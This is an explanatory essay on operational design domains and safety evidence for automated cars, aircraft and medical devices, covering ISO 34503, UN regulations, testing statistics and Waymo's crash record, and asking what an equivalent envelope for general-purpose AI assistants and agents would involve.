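# Operational design domains and the missing deployment envelope for general-purpose AI

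## What an operating envelope is

An operating envelope is the stated set of conditions, uses or actions for which somebody has approved a system. Automated cars, aircraft and medical devices all have one, and their makers gather safety evidence within it. Much of the newer software called artificial intelligence (AI) has no operating envelope or equivalent.

Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs driverless taxis in California and may carry passengers only inside a mapped area. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) gives the other limits as of August 2026. The cars could drive on roads of every type and speed limit, by day or night, in any rain or fog, but could not run driverless when there was a widespread buildup of snow or ice on the road. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved those terms.

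Users may ask a chat assistant, an AI product that answers in conversation, for a sonnet, the dose of a medicine for a small child, or a reading of a contract under the law of a country that the developer never considered. The developer's terms of use forbid some requests, and the assistant refuses some others, but usually no document sets out the questions, users and circumstances for which tests have shown the assistant to be safe.

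### The car, the aircraft and the medical device

Each industry has its own name for its envelope. In automated driving it is the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, speeds, traffic and other conditions that the maker designed the driving system for. In aviation it is the flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. A medical device's legal envelope is its intended use, which is what the maker says the device is for. European Union law on AI uses the term "intended purpose" instead. An ODD and a flight envelope describe mostly physical conditions, which instruments can measure. Intended use describes a purpose and a patient, which a device often cannot check. Chat assistants are more like medical devices than cars in this respect, so some of the car industry's engineering is hard to apply to them.

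The standard definition of an ODD, in SAE International's document J3016, is the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system ... is specifically designed to function" (SAE International, 2021). SAE is an association of engineers. The conditions include limits on geography, surroundings and time of day, as well as the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. All of them must hold at once. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle designed to run on a military base only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. That vehicle would be outside its ODD if it drove at 20 mph on the same base after dark.

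The manufacturer chooses the conditions a system is designed for. SAE notes that this choice may reflect business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, as well as technical ones. Two systems can therefore have different ODDs even for the same road. According to the 2025 version of California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle testing permit holders*, WeRide had approval to operate in San Jose and Santa Clara only during the day, at up to 50 mph, and in nothing worse than light inclement weather. Zoox could operate at any hour, but only in Foster City and one part of San Francisco, and at up to 45 mph.

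A system's target operational domain is the set of real conditions in the place where it will work, which the ODD may or may not cover. Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026 and, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), was still testing its cars in snow two months later. Winter weather is part of the target operational domain in Denver even if the ODD excludes it.

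### Levels of automation, and what "unlimited" means

J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and only the upper levels matter here. At levels 1 and 2, a person still drives, with help. From level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. A level 3 system may prompt a person to take over, and that person must be ready to do so. A level 4 system, such as Waymo's driverless taxis, must bring the car to a minimal risk condition without human help if it cannot continue. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the chance of a crash. For systems other than vehicles, the term can also cover a reduced state.

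Levels 1 to 4 all have limited ODDs. Manufacturers design level 3 and 4 features to monitor their own limits and prevent operation outside them, but with a level 2 feature, the driver has to notice when the car is outside those limits.

Level 5 has no ODD, or has an unlimited one in the terms of *Road Vehicles*, ISO's standard for specifying ODDs. SAE International takes this to mean that the car can go anywhere in its region of the world, under all road conditions in which a typically skilled human driver could reasonably drive. It may still be unable to drive in a white-out snowstorm, on a flooded road or on glare ice, and would then pull over and wait. So even a level 5 car has a fixed task, driving on roads, and can be judged against an ordinary driver. A chat assistant resembles a level 5 car in that nobody has listed its permitted conditions, but its task is open, and it can't be judged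 against one kind of person because the relevant skill depends on the question. A question about a child's medicine calls for comparison with a pharmacist, and one about a contract for comparison with a lawyer.

### What approval claims and what it leaves unsaid

A regulator who approves a system within an envelope accepts that the system is acceptably safe while the envelope's conditions hold. According to guidance from the University of York, the developer of an automated vehicle has to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state by returning control to a driver or stopping. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions may have to tighten them.

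This kind of approval doesn't cover how well the system performs outside the envelope, except for its ability to recognize that it is outside and stop. The system can still fail inside the envelope, where some situations may not have been tested.

For example, in November 2026 Waymo's approved weather terms covered all rain and excluded only snow and ice. They did not mention standing water, so under that wording a car in a flooded street was still inside its ODD. On 18 November heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco, and Waymo suspended its service that day. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* described one robotaxi blocking a flooded intersection and another disabled on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard. In May, according to the Los Angeles Times, the company had already recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove into flooded roads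 in Texas, and had then put tighter weather constraints on its cars.

Freeways were likewise an approved road type until 11 November, when the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The agency said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The latest incidents happened after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections to its software. The ban stays until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

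The approval still had some value. In August a Waymo spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company's cars were involved in an estimated 94% fewer collisions causing serious injury (*Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*, 2026). By then they had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver. The estimate is the company's own, and cars with a good average record over the whole envelope can still behave badly in one part of it. The envelope also listed freeways as a separate item, so the DMV could remove them without changing the approval for city streets.

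*ODD-diLLMma*, by Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum, provides some systematic evidence on how often failures occur inside and outside an ODD. They studied openpilot, a commercial driver-support system that turns camera images into steering angles, by feeding the same images to three versions of the software. They counted a failure when the steering angles differed by more than 45 degrees and a pass when all three agreed to within one degree. They then sampled 250 passes and 250 failures from each of two datasets collected by openpilot's maker, and judged by eye whether each image lay inside the published ODD. In the first dataset, 76% of the passes and 31% of the failures were inside the ODD, compared with 89% and 26% in the second.

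Disagreement between versions is a proxy for failure, since the old version may be the one that is wrong, and no car crashed in the study. Still, the stated ODD separated easier images from harder ones, but more than a quarter of the failures occurred inside it, where the system was supposed to be safe. One image inside the ODD showed a hiking trail. Nobody had intended openpilot to steer along a trail, but nothing in the published list excluded it.

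### The untested part

Automated cars and chat assistants both rely on learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting a very large number of internal values to examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. An engineer cannot tell from those values what the model will do with an input unlike the examples. Engineers therefore have to rely heavily on testing, and they need to know how much of the envelope the tests have covered.

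That share is called coverage, and it means little unless we know what was counted. Suppose an ODD allows 5 types of road, 6 kinds of weather, 4 periods of the day and 10 bands of speed. Ten well-chosen test drives can include each of these conditions at least once, which gives 100% coverage of single conditions. But the conditions form 1,200 combinations (5 × 6 × 4 × 10), and the same ten drives may cover only ten of them, or under 1%.

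Some untested combinations are more worrying than others. From here on, a situation met in use is called novel if it differs from every tested situation in a way that could change how the system behaves. A lorry in an unfamiliar shade of green makes a situation novel only if the shade could affect what the car does, which is often hard to know beforehand with a learned model.

Developers in safety-critical industries gather their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Without an operating envelope, the safety case has no defined environment.

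General-purpose AI causes trouble here. The term covers any AI model or system that can do many different tasks, including ones its developer did not plan for. It includes chat assistants and agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as files, programs and web services. An agent has a permission boundary, the set of actions it is technically able or authorised to take, which is easy to mistake for an operating envelope. But an agent with access to a company's payment system can have permission to pay invoices without anyone having shown that it pays them safely.

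### Five jobs

An envelope is useful only if the developer states it precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a given situation falls inside it.

The envelope has to be stated before the system is tested inside it, because the statement determines what the tests must contain. *OpenODD Concept Paper 2*, from ASAM, which writes standards for the car industry, contrasts a low-speed shuttle on a fixed urban route with a system for dry, four-lane divided motorways. The shuttle needs tests with pedestrians and cyclists because it will meet them, but such tests would mostly waste effort for the motorway system.

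The third job is detecting an envelope exit, the moment when conditions or actions pass outside the envelope. A person or a system has to notice it in time. Waymo designs its cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition when they encounter conditions outside their operating parameters. It also reserves the right to narrow those parameters by hour, place or weather, so on a given day the cars may be operating within much tighter limits than the state has approved.

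Developers also want to widen an envelope as evidence accumulates. Waymo's first California DMV permit for commercial service, issued in 2021, covered parts of two counties, roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph, rain and light fog. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger service, approved an expansion across 18 counties, effective on the 14th (CPUC, 2026). Snow is the next candidate. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo said it was applying to winter weather the same approach it had used to validate its system for rain, fog and sandstorms.

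The last job is dealing with use outside the envelope, since some will happen whatever the developer has written. Medicine has the most experience with this through off-label use, which means using an approved medical product for a purpose, in a patient group or in a way that its approved labelling doesn't cover. Somebody has to decide whether to allow such use, who is responsible for it and how to learn from the results.

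The sections below cover these jobs in that order, using examples from cars, aircraft and medical devices, and then apply them to general-purpose AI, for which the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed an extended form of the ODD in 2023. General-purpose AI can also be compared to human professionals such as doctors and electricians. They are general workers too, and the law gives each a scope of practice, the acts that a licensed professional may perform.

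### The question

Every car, aircraft and drug has some untested uses, so untested uses alone are no objection to a chat assistant. The assistant should be judged on whether the untested part is limited, both in size and in the harm it could cause.

Let *u* be the share of all uses that fall in situations the tests did not cover, and let *H* be the greatest harm that one such use can cause. The average harm per use from untested situations is then at most *u* × *H*. This bound is crude, because most untested uses end well, but it separates two ways of being safe. A developer can reduce *u*, by testing more or by refusing use outside the tested conditions, or limit the harm *H* that any one untested use can cause.

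For a robotaxi, both *u* and *H* can be estimated or bounded to some degree. The map, the weather restrictions and the fleet's records help estimate *u* if there is an agreed measure of coverage. The car's speed and weight and the number of people nearby limit *H* for a single trip, but a fault in shared software can recur across thousands of cars.

For a chat assistant, there is no agreed list of situations from which to calculate *u*, and *H* depends on what a stranger does with the answer. For an agent, *u* may also be unknown, but a developer who only lets the agent read one folder caps *H* at a low level without listing any conditions of use. Whether general-purpose AI needs an operating envelope depends a good deal on how well such caps can substitute for one.

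## Writing down where an automated car may drive

Car makers have a common reference for writing ODDs, ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, 2023). It lists the conditions an ODD can mention and gives rules for stating limits on them.

ISO sorts the conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is everything with a fixed location. It includes zones, such as a mapped service area, a school zone or a port, and the drivable area (the type of road and its slope, curves, lanes, signs, edges and surface). It also includes junctions and roadside structures, permanent or temporary. Traffic lights and lifting bridges count as scenery because they change state but stay in the same place. Environmental conditions are temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are things that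 move, including the car itself, so its speed can be one of the limits.

The writer of an ODD may choose how much detail to give, but a broad term includes everything that falls under it, so an ODD that allows rain also allows a cloudburst. If a system can cope only with light rain, its maker has to state that limit, for example as less than 2.5 mm an hour, the figure ISO uses. Likewise, an ODD that names a zone includes everything inside it that the maker has not expressly excluded. Limits can depend on one another, as when a car may travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. They can also include a duration, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain.

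A city council can write a target operational domain because it describes a place rather than a system. The council could set out the conditions on its streets and ask bidders for a taxi service whose ODD covers all of them. The maker needs some way to reduce the risk when the car meets a condition its ODD leaves out. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD can list everything that occurs on real streets, so it asks for an objective boundary and a car that can fall back safely on reaching it. To detect that boundary, the car has to compare its ODD with the current operational domain, ISO's term for the conditions around the car at that moment.

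The writer also has to decide whether the car may drive in conditions the document doesn't mention. The writer can list the permitted conditions and forbid everything else, or list the exclusions and permit everything else. ISO's format allows for inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements. The choice matters most when the writer forgets something. If nobody thought about trams, a list of permitted road users keeps the car away from tram routes and the company loses some trips, while a list of exclusions allows the car to drive among trams.

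### An ODD for a city taxi

The table below is a short ODD for an invented driverless taxi service. The numbers are also invented, except for ISO's figure for light rain. The ODD excludes anything not listed.

| Condition | Limit | Source of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Mapped city zone, except the port | Satellite position and map |
| Road type | Distributor and local roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h | Map |
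| Car's speed | Up to 50 km/h in dry weather, 30 km/h in any rain | Wheel sensors |
| Rain | Under 2.5 mm/h, averaged over five minutes | Nearest rain gauge |
| Visibility | At least 200 m | Roadside visibility sensors |
| Time of day | 06:00 to 22:00 | Clock |
| Other road users | Cars, lorries, buses, motorcycles, bicycles, pedestrians | Cameras, radar and laser scanners |

Two people with the same readings would agree on whether the automated taxi may operate and how fast it may go. At three in the afternoon, on a local road with 1 mm/h of rain and 400 m of visibility, it may carry passengers at up to 30 km/h. If the rain reaches 3 mm/h, it may not operate at all, regardless of visibility.

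But suppose the rain stops at noon and a blocked drain leaves 20 cm of water across a local road. The rain gauge reads zero, the air is clear and the taxi satisfies every row. ISO classes rainfall as an environmental condition and the road surface as scenery, so a limit on rain does not cover standing water. Waymo's approved weather terms did not cover it either.

In practice, the rule that anything unlisted is excluded works only within the categories the writer thought of. A tram is an unlisted kind of road user, so it is clearly excluded. But the table has no category for road surface, so it can't be used to decide whether the taxi may enter the flood. Applying the rule strictly would seem to keep the taxi out, but it would also keep it off streets with wet leaves, new tarmac or Christmas lights, which the table doesn't list either. Every street has some property that nobody wrote down,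 so under the strict reading the taxi could not drive on any of them.

The table also leaves unclear what happens after a football match, when supporters walk along the carriageway between the cars instead of crossing it. It lists pedestrians, but a limit on their number would address the crowd's density and not its behaviour. The UN's working group on automated driving ran into this problem while drafting guidance in April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules, the University of Warwick's engineering group WMG asked for a correction to one sentence because an ODD does not define traffic behaviour.

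### How written ODDs go wrong

Many published ODDs are much less exact than the taxi's. Hildebrandt and colleagues, who tested openpilot, also read the public descriptions of ten driving systems from comma.ai (openpilot's maker), General Motors and Tesla. Most of the descriptions were lists of exclusions. General Motors excluded "rain" for its Super Cruise system, and comma.ai excluded "heavy rain". Tesla excluded "heavy rain" for most of its features but "rain" for Full Self-Driving (Beta). It presumably meant different things by the two terms, but it gave no figure for either. Several descriptions excluded "sharp" curves without stating a radius, which engineers can measure.

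Openpilot's description also left its list of exclusions open-ended. The conditions that could impair the system "include, but are not limited to" those listed, and the entry for poor visibility ended in "etc." No one can therefore establish that a given road is inside the ODD, because a condition not on the list might exclude it.

These descriptions were for drivers, and the companies' engineers may have worked from more exact ones. That is only a partial defence, because the driver of a level 2 car has to watch for the limits using only the public wording.

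A numerical limit can also fail if no instrument measures the relevant condition where the car is. ISO requires makers to define conditions so that the system can tell whether it is still within them, but leaves the requirements for monitoring out of the standard. At the taxi's rain limit of 2.5 mm/h, about 0.2 mm of water falls in five minutes (2.5 ÷ 12). A common type of rain gauge counts in steps of 0.2 mm, so a single count at a gauge some distance from the car may separate permitted from forbidden weather. The company could instead set a limit on something the car measures, such as the distance at which its laser scanner still detects objects. The car could then check whether it was within the limit, but a regulator could no longer check this against weather records.

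Omissions are harder to repair than vague words because nobody knows to look for them. Besides the hiking trail described earlier, Hildebrandt and colleagues found an image of a drive-through restaurant lane that was inside openpilot's written ODD but probably outside the intended one. ISO lets users add conditions to its list if they justify the addition and supply a measure, but this only helps once somebody has thought of the missing condition.

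In the same study, 46.4% of the images sampled from one comma.ai dataset and 42.4% of those from the other were outside openpilot's ODD, counting both the images on which the software passed and those on which it failed. In a third sample, from dashcam videos with no connection to the company, the figure was 63.4%. Among the images on which the software failed, intersections were the most common reason for being outside the ODD.

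Those percentages probably overstate the share of all driving that falls outside the ODD, because failures, which were more often outside it, made up half of each sample but only about 2% of the images the researchers started with. Openpilot also may not have been steering when the images from outside the ODD were recorded. But a company that trains or tests on its recordings without sorting them can still end up with evidence about the wrong conditions.

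Sorting the images was difficult even by hand. The researchers first judged them separately against 11 conditions, then had to meet, agree on rules for the unclear cases and go through all the images again. Their automated method turns each line of the ODD into a yes-or-no question and has an AI model answer it for every image. This is also a fair check on how the ODD is written, because an engineer can't build a test from a line that can't be turned into a question with a definite answer.

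### What the law asks for

In 2020 the United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation 157, which covers only level 3 lane keeping on motorway-type roads. The regulators set the outer limits, including a top speed of 60 km/h, which in practice meant slow traffic. A manufacturer then defines a narrower ODD "within the boundaries fixed by this regulation", as quoted by DGITM (2022), part of the French transport ministry.

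Two years later the forum widened the envelope by changing one number, the maximum speed, from 60 to 130 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at the same braking force a car needs about 4.7 times as far to stop from 130 km/h as from 60 ((130 ÷ 60)² ≈ 4.7). Its sensors must therefore recognise a stationary obstacle from much further away.

The forum's newer rules cover automated driving in general. It adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to the law firm Bennett Jones in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two texts, under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold. It covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to UNECE (2026), the UN commission that hosts the forum. UN Global Technical Regulation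 No. 26 also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

The global regulation becomes law in a country only if that country adopts it. Each country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it but can give notice that it will not, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley considered it almost certain that the United States would not copy the text into its own regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, and none of the 15 possible chapters it has named is devoted to the ODD.

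Both UN texts depend more on safety cases than on tests with a pass mark. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the working group, told the forum in March that the texts rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service, according to the session report published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The performance requirements are general. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and must at least match that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

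Without a fixed set of tests, much depends on what the manufacturer writes in the ODD. The European Commission proposed guidance under which assessors would choose confirmatory tests based on the ODD, the feature and the scenarios in the safety case. The tests could be run inside the ODD, at its boundary or beyond it.

Sidley described what the January draft required an ODD description to contain:

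- geographic limits
- road characteristics, including road type, road conditions and speed limits
- environmental conditions, including weather and lighting
- the main dynamic elements, such as other road users and the traffic context

The taxi's table has something under each of these. The entry for road conditions would require the company to consider the surface, and might lead it to set a limit on standing water. The football supporters would remain a problem. The list also gives topics without a common vocabulary or units, so one manufacturer could write "light rain" where another writes 2.5 mm/h.

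GlobalAutoRegs records that in May 2026 the working group listed a taxonomy for describing ODDs among the matters that the first versions had not addressed, along with remote assistance and connectivity, and that in September the description of ODDs was still among the tasks for the group's second phase. The new group planned its first meeting for December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.

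The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the car industry's US trade body, doubts that more detail is needed. It supported the global regulation but told NHTSA that ISO 34503 already covers how to specify an ODD. It also argued that manufacturers have their own reason to be precise, since a loosely defined ODD gives them more to validate.

A maker whose ODD is so broad that it covers all rain has to show that its car is safe in all rain. By contrast, a maker that uses a vague term such as "light rain" can test at 1 mm/h and leave the driver to assume that 4 mm/h is covered. An assessor might object under Regulation No. 185, but where manufacturers certify their own cars, nobody has to question the wording before the car goes on sale. Requiring makers to use ISO 34503 would prevent the ambiguity, but its use is voluntary.

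The Alliance also complained that the draft did not make clear how a manufacturer should handle changes to an ODD after certification. A proposed passage in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) partly answers this for moves into new areas. If a new area lies within the existing limits, and the manufacturer has considered its conditions, the ODD may not need to change. If traffic law or behaviour there differs from what the system has been shown to handle, the manufacturer must amend the safety case. The taxi company could therefore expand to a second city with the same kinds of road and weather and change only the map in its ODD, but it would still need new evidence if drivers there treated a red light differently.

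## How much testing inside the envelope can show

Once a maker has written an ODD, it can draw tests from it, and the simplest good result is a long run of tests without a failure. Suppose each trial, such as a trip or a mile, fails with probability *p*. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or worse with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%, so that a system as bad as *p* would pass by luck no more than one time in twenty:

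(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures.

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used the United States death rate for 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial and *p* is the death rate per mile, 3/*p* is about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving was not a practical way to assess safety.

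The 275 million miles is a minimum that assumes no deaths. After one death, the same confidence takes about 4.7/*p*, or 435 million miles. Showing that a car is better than human drivers by some margin takes far more, and RAND's figure for a 20% improvement was 5 billion miles. Over that distance, we would expect human drivers to cause about 55 deaths and the better car about 44. At this level of confidence, chance alone can move a count of 44 by about 11, so 5 billion miles is only just enough to distinguish the two.

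*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind use the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. After a single death, the bell curve gives an upper limit of about 2.6 expected deaths, whereas an exact calculation gives 4.7. The required distance is still long when calculated exactly.

### What the calculation assumes

The 3/*p* bound needs independent trials, a system that stays the same and test conditions that match those in use.

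Miles of driving are not strictly independent. Three thousand trips along one route at noon mostly repeat the same few situations, and cars running the same software share its faults. Deaths aren't independent either, since one crash can kill several people.

An envelope helps most with matching test conditions to deployment conditions. Without one, a tester can still count failure-free trials, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the mix of cases the tester happened to try. The ODD specifies which conditions belong in the sample but usually not how often each occurs, and the bound depends on that too.

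If the invented city taxi from the previous section drives 3 million miles without a failure, 5% of them in rain, its failure rate for that mix of weather is below 1 per million miles with 95% confidence. But only 150,000 of the miles were wet, so the bound for rain alone is 20 per million. If the company then moves the taxi to a city where 30% of the miles are wet, the same evidence is consistent with up to 6 failures per million miles (30% × 20). The bound is six times as high, even though the taxi and its ODD are unchanged and every mile in the new city is inside the envelope. The company could tighten the bound by driving more in the rain, or avoid the problem by excluding rain from the ODD.

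Software updates are harder to deal with because, strictly, the miles driven before an update belong to a different system, so the count restarts at zero. When Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers, it pools the miles from its software releases because splitting them would leave too few for each release. It notes that researchers studying automatic braking pool data from several manufacturers in the same way. Pooling gives a fair picture of the fleet's record so far, but it can't show that the newest release is as safe as earlier ones.

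Even a large fleet would struggle to test each release for fatal crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless total at 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025. Waymo reported a total of 271.3 million as of June 2026. At that pace, about 3.9 million miles a week, the fleet would need 16 months to drive 275 million miles on one unchanged release.

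Injuries are much more common than deaths, so injury data can reveal a difference in safety sooner. Human drivers covering Waymo's weekly distance would be involved in about 15 crashes with an injury, compared with about 3 at Waymo's past rate. If the whole fleet ran a new release, one ordinary week would be enough to show that the release was still safer than the average human driver. It would take about six months to detect that the release was 20% worse than the previous one. In both cases, the public would already be riding in the cars while the data was being collected.

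### Looking for failures on purpose

Most miles are uneventful, so road testing is a slow way to encounter dangerous situations. In scenario testing, engineers instead specify a situation, such as a cyclist emerging from behind a parked van, and run it on a track or in simulation at different speeds and distances. A thousand such runs may include more near-collisions than a million ordinary miles.

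The main standard for this work is ISO 21448, published in 2022, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as when a working camera sees a reflection and the software takes it for a car. The standard sorts situations into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is safe:

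| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Tests confirm that the system copes | The developer must fix the system or narrow the ODD |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has looked, but the system would cope | The developer must search for these |

For the city taxi, a street under 20 cm of water starts out as an unknown unsafe situation. It becomes known when an engineer thinks of it or a car drives into it. The company can then exclude standing water from the ODD, or program the taxi to stop for it and test that it does. Nobody can count the unknown unsafe situations directly, so under ISO 21448 the developer sets a criterion for acceptable risk and argues from the evidence that the remaining risk meets it. The rate at which testing still finds new situations gives some idea of how many are left, as the next section explains.

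A list of attributes makes part of the search systematic. Suppose an ODD has 12 attributes, such as road type, rain and time of day, and each can take 4 values. That gives 4¹², or 16,777,216, combinations. If each combination takes one minute to simulate, a thousand computers could run them all in 12 days. With 20 attributes, they would need about 2,000 years.

Engineers often settle for covering every pair of values, on the theory that most faults need only one or two conditions to trigger them. Twelve attributes form 66 pairs with 16 combinations of values each, or 1,056 combinations to cover. Each test covers 66 of these, so at least 16 tests are necessary. A standard design called an orthogonal array covers all 1,056 in 64 tests, but those tests exercise only about one in 262,000 of the possible combinations of all 12 attributes.

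Those 64 tests would include rain at night and rain on a bend, but perhaps not rain at night on a bend. They would not include a flooded street unless somebody had made standing water one of the 12 attributes. Leaving it out would not lower the coverage figure, which counts only the listed attributes.

Scenario tests also don't give a failure rate by themselves. If a car fails 3 of 64 scenarios, its crash rate could be high or negligible, depending on how often those three situations occur on the road. To estimate the rate, the developer has to multiply each scenario's frequency by the chance of failing it and add up the results. For rare situations, the frequency may be little more than a guess.

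*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic traffic instead of running scenarios from a list. In about 6,000 test runs, the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed roughly once every 240 miles, which the paper puts at about 2,000 times the human rate. The simulator gave the software perfect information about the objects around it, so the result excludes failures of cameras and other sensors. The result's accuracy also depends on how closely the simulated traffic matches real traffic.

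### When the required rate is very low

Some systems have to be so reliable that no test programme could demonstrate it, as Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the kind aviation sets for its most serious failures, the required testing time, 3/*p*, is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take 340 years. Running several separately written versions of the software and letting them vote doesn't avoid the problem, because showing that the versions don't fail together takes just as much testing.

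The required rate for cars is much less extreme. At an average of 25 mph, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours. A large robotaxi fleet can therefore hope to gather the evidence by driving, which an aircraft maker can't do with test flights.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that an assessor who starts with no real opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for some period without failure, should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failure. A thousand hours without failure are therefore decent evidence about the next ten hours but poor evidence about the next million.

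The usual reply is that assessors already know something from the design, earlier versions or tests of components, and can combine this with the test results. Zhao, Robu, Flynn and colleagues applied this idea to automated cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial belief from the assessor and makes the least favourable assumptions about the rest.

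How much driving this saves depends heavily on the assessor's prior belief. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before any driving that a car's death rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate. Under the least favourable assumption about the other 10%, the assessor would need about 76 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million from driving alone. An assessor who starts 50% sure would need about 300 million, so the prior evidence would not reduce the driving needed.

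The 90% then has to be justified. Waymo has offered one kind of prior evidence by simulating its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the mistakes that kill people today, but human crashes can't include mistakes that only a machine would make, and an assessor of a learned model knows least about those beforehand.

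### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to the distance in the RAND calculation, but the company says they are too few to assess fatal crashes separately, so it groups them with serious-injury crashes. The evidence on less severe outcomes is now strong.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which Waymo lists as its own research. It compares Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles to January 2025 with police-reported crashes of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes involving any injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

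The main check from outside Waymo comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers finance, according to Claims Journal's *Institute Says Self-Driving Cars Could Prevent Only a Third of U.S. Crashes* (2020). For the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the incident reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

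The table shows these results alongside Waymo's own figures to June 2026. The first two intervals come from the journal paper. The others are calculated from the crash counts and account only for random variation in Waymo's count, treating the human rate as exact.

| Source | Miles | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7m | Intersection crashes between vehicles, any injury | 96% | 87–99% |
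| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7m | Intersection crashes between vehicles, airbag deployed | 91% | 76–98% |
| Waymo | 271.3m | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo | 271.3m | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50m | Police-reportable crash | 68% | 60–76% |

The figure for serious injuries rests on 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The interval is wide because there were so few crashes, but the result is still far from showing no improvement. The IIHS study isn't fully independent because its mileage data came from Waymo, and no other company publishes its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies, but this can't show whether any company's crash rate is high or low.

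The average combines results that vary a good deal by city and type of crash. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. In Waymo's own data, single-vehicle injury crashes fell by 97%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by 48%.

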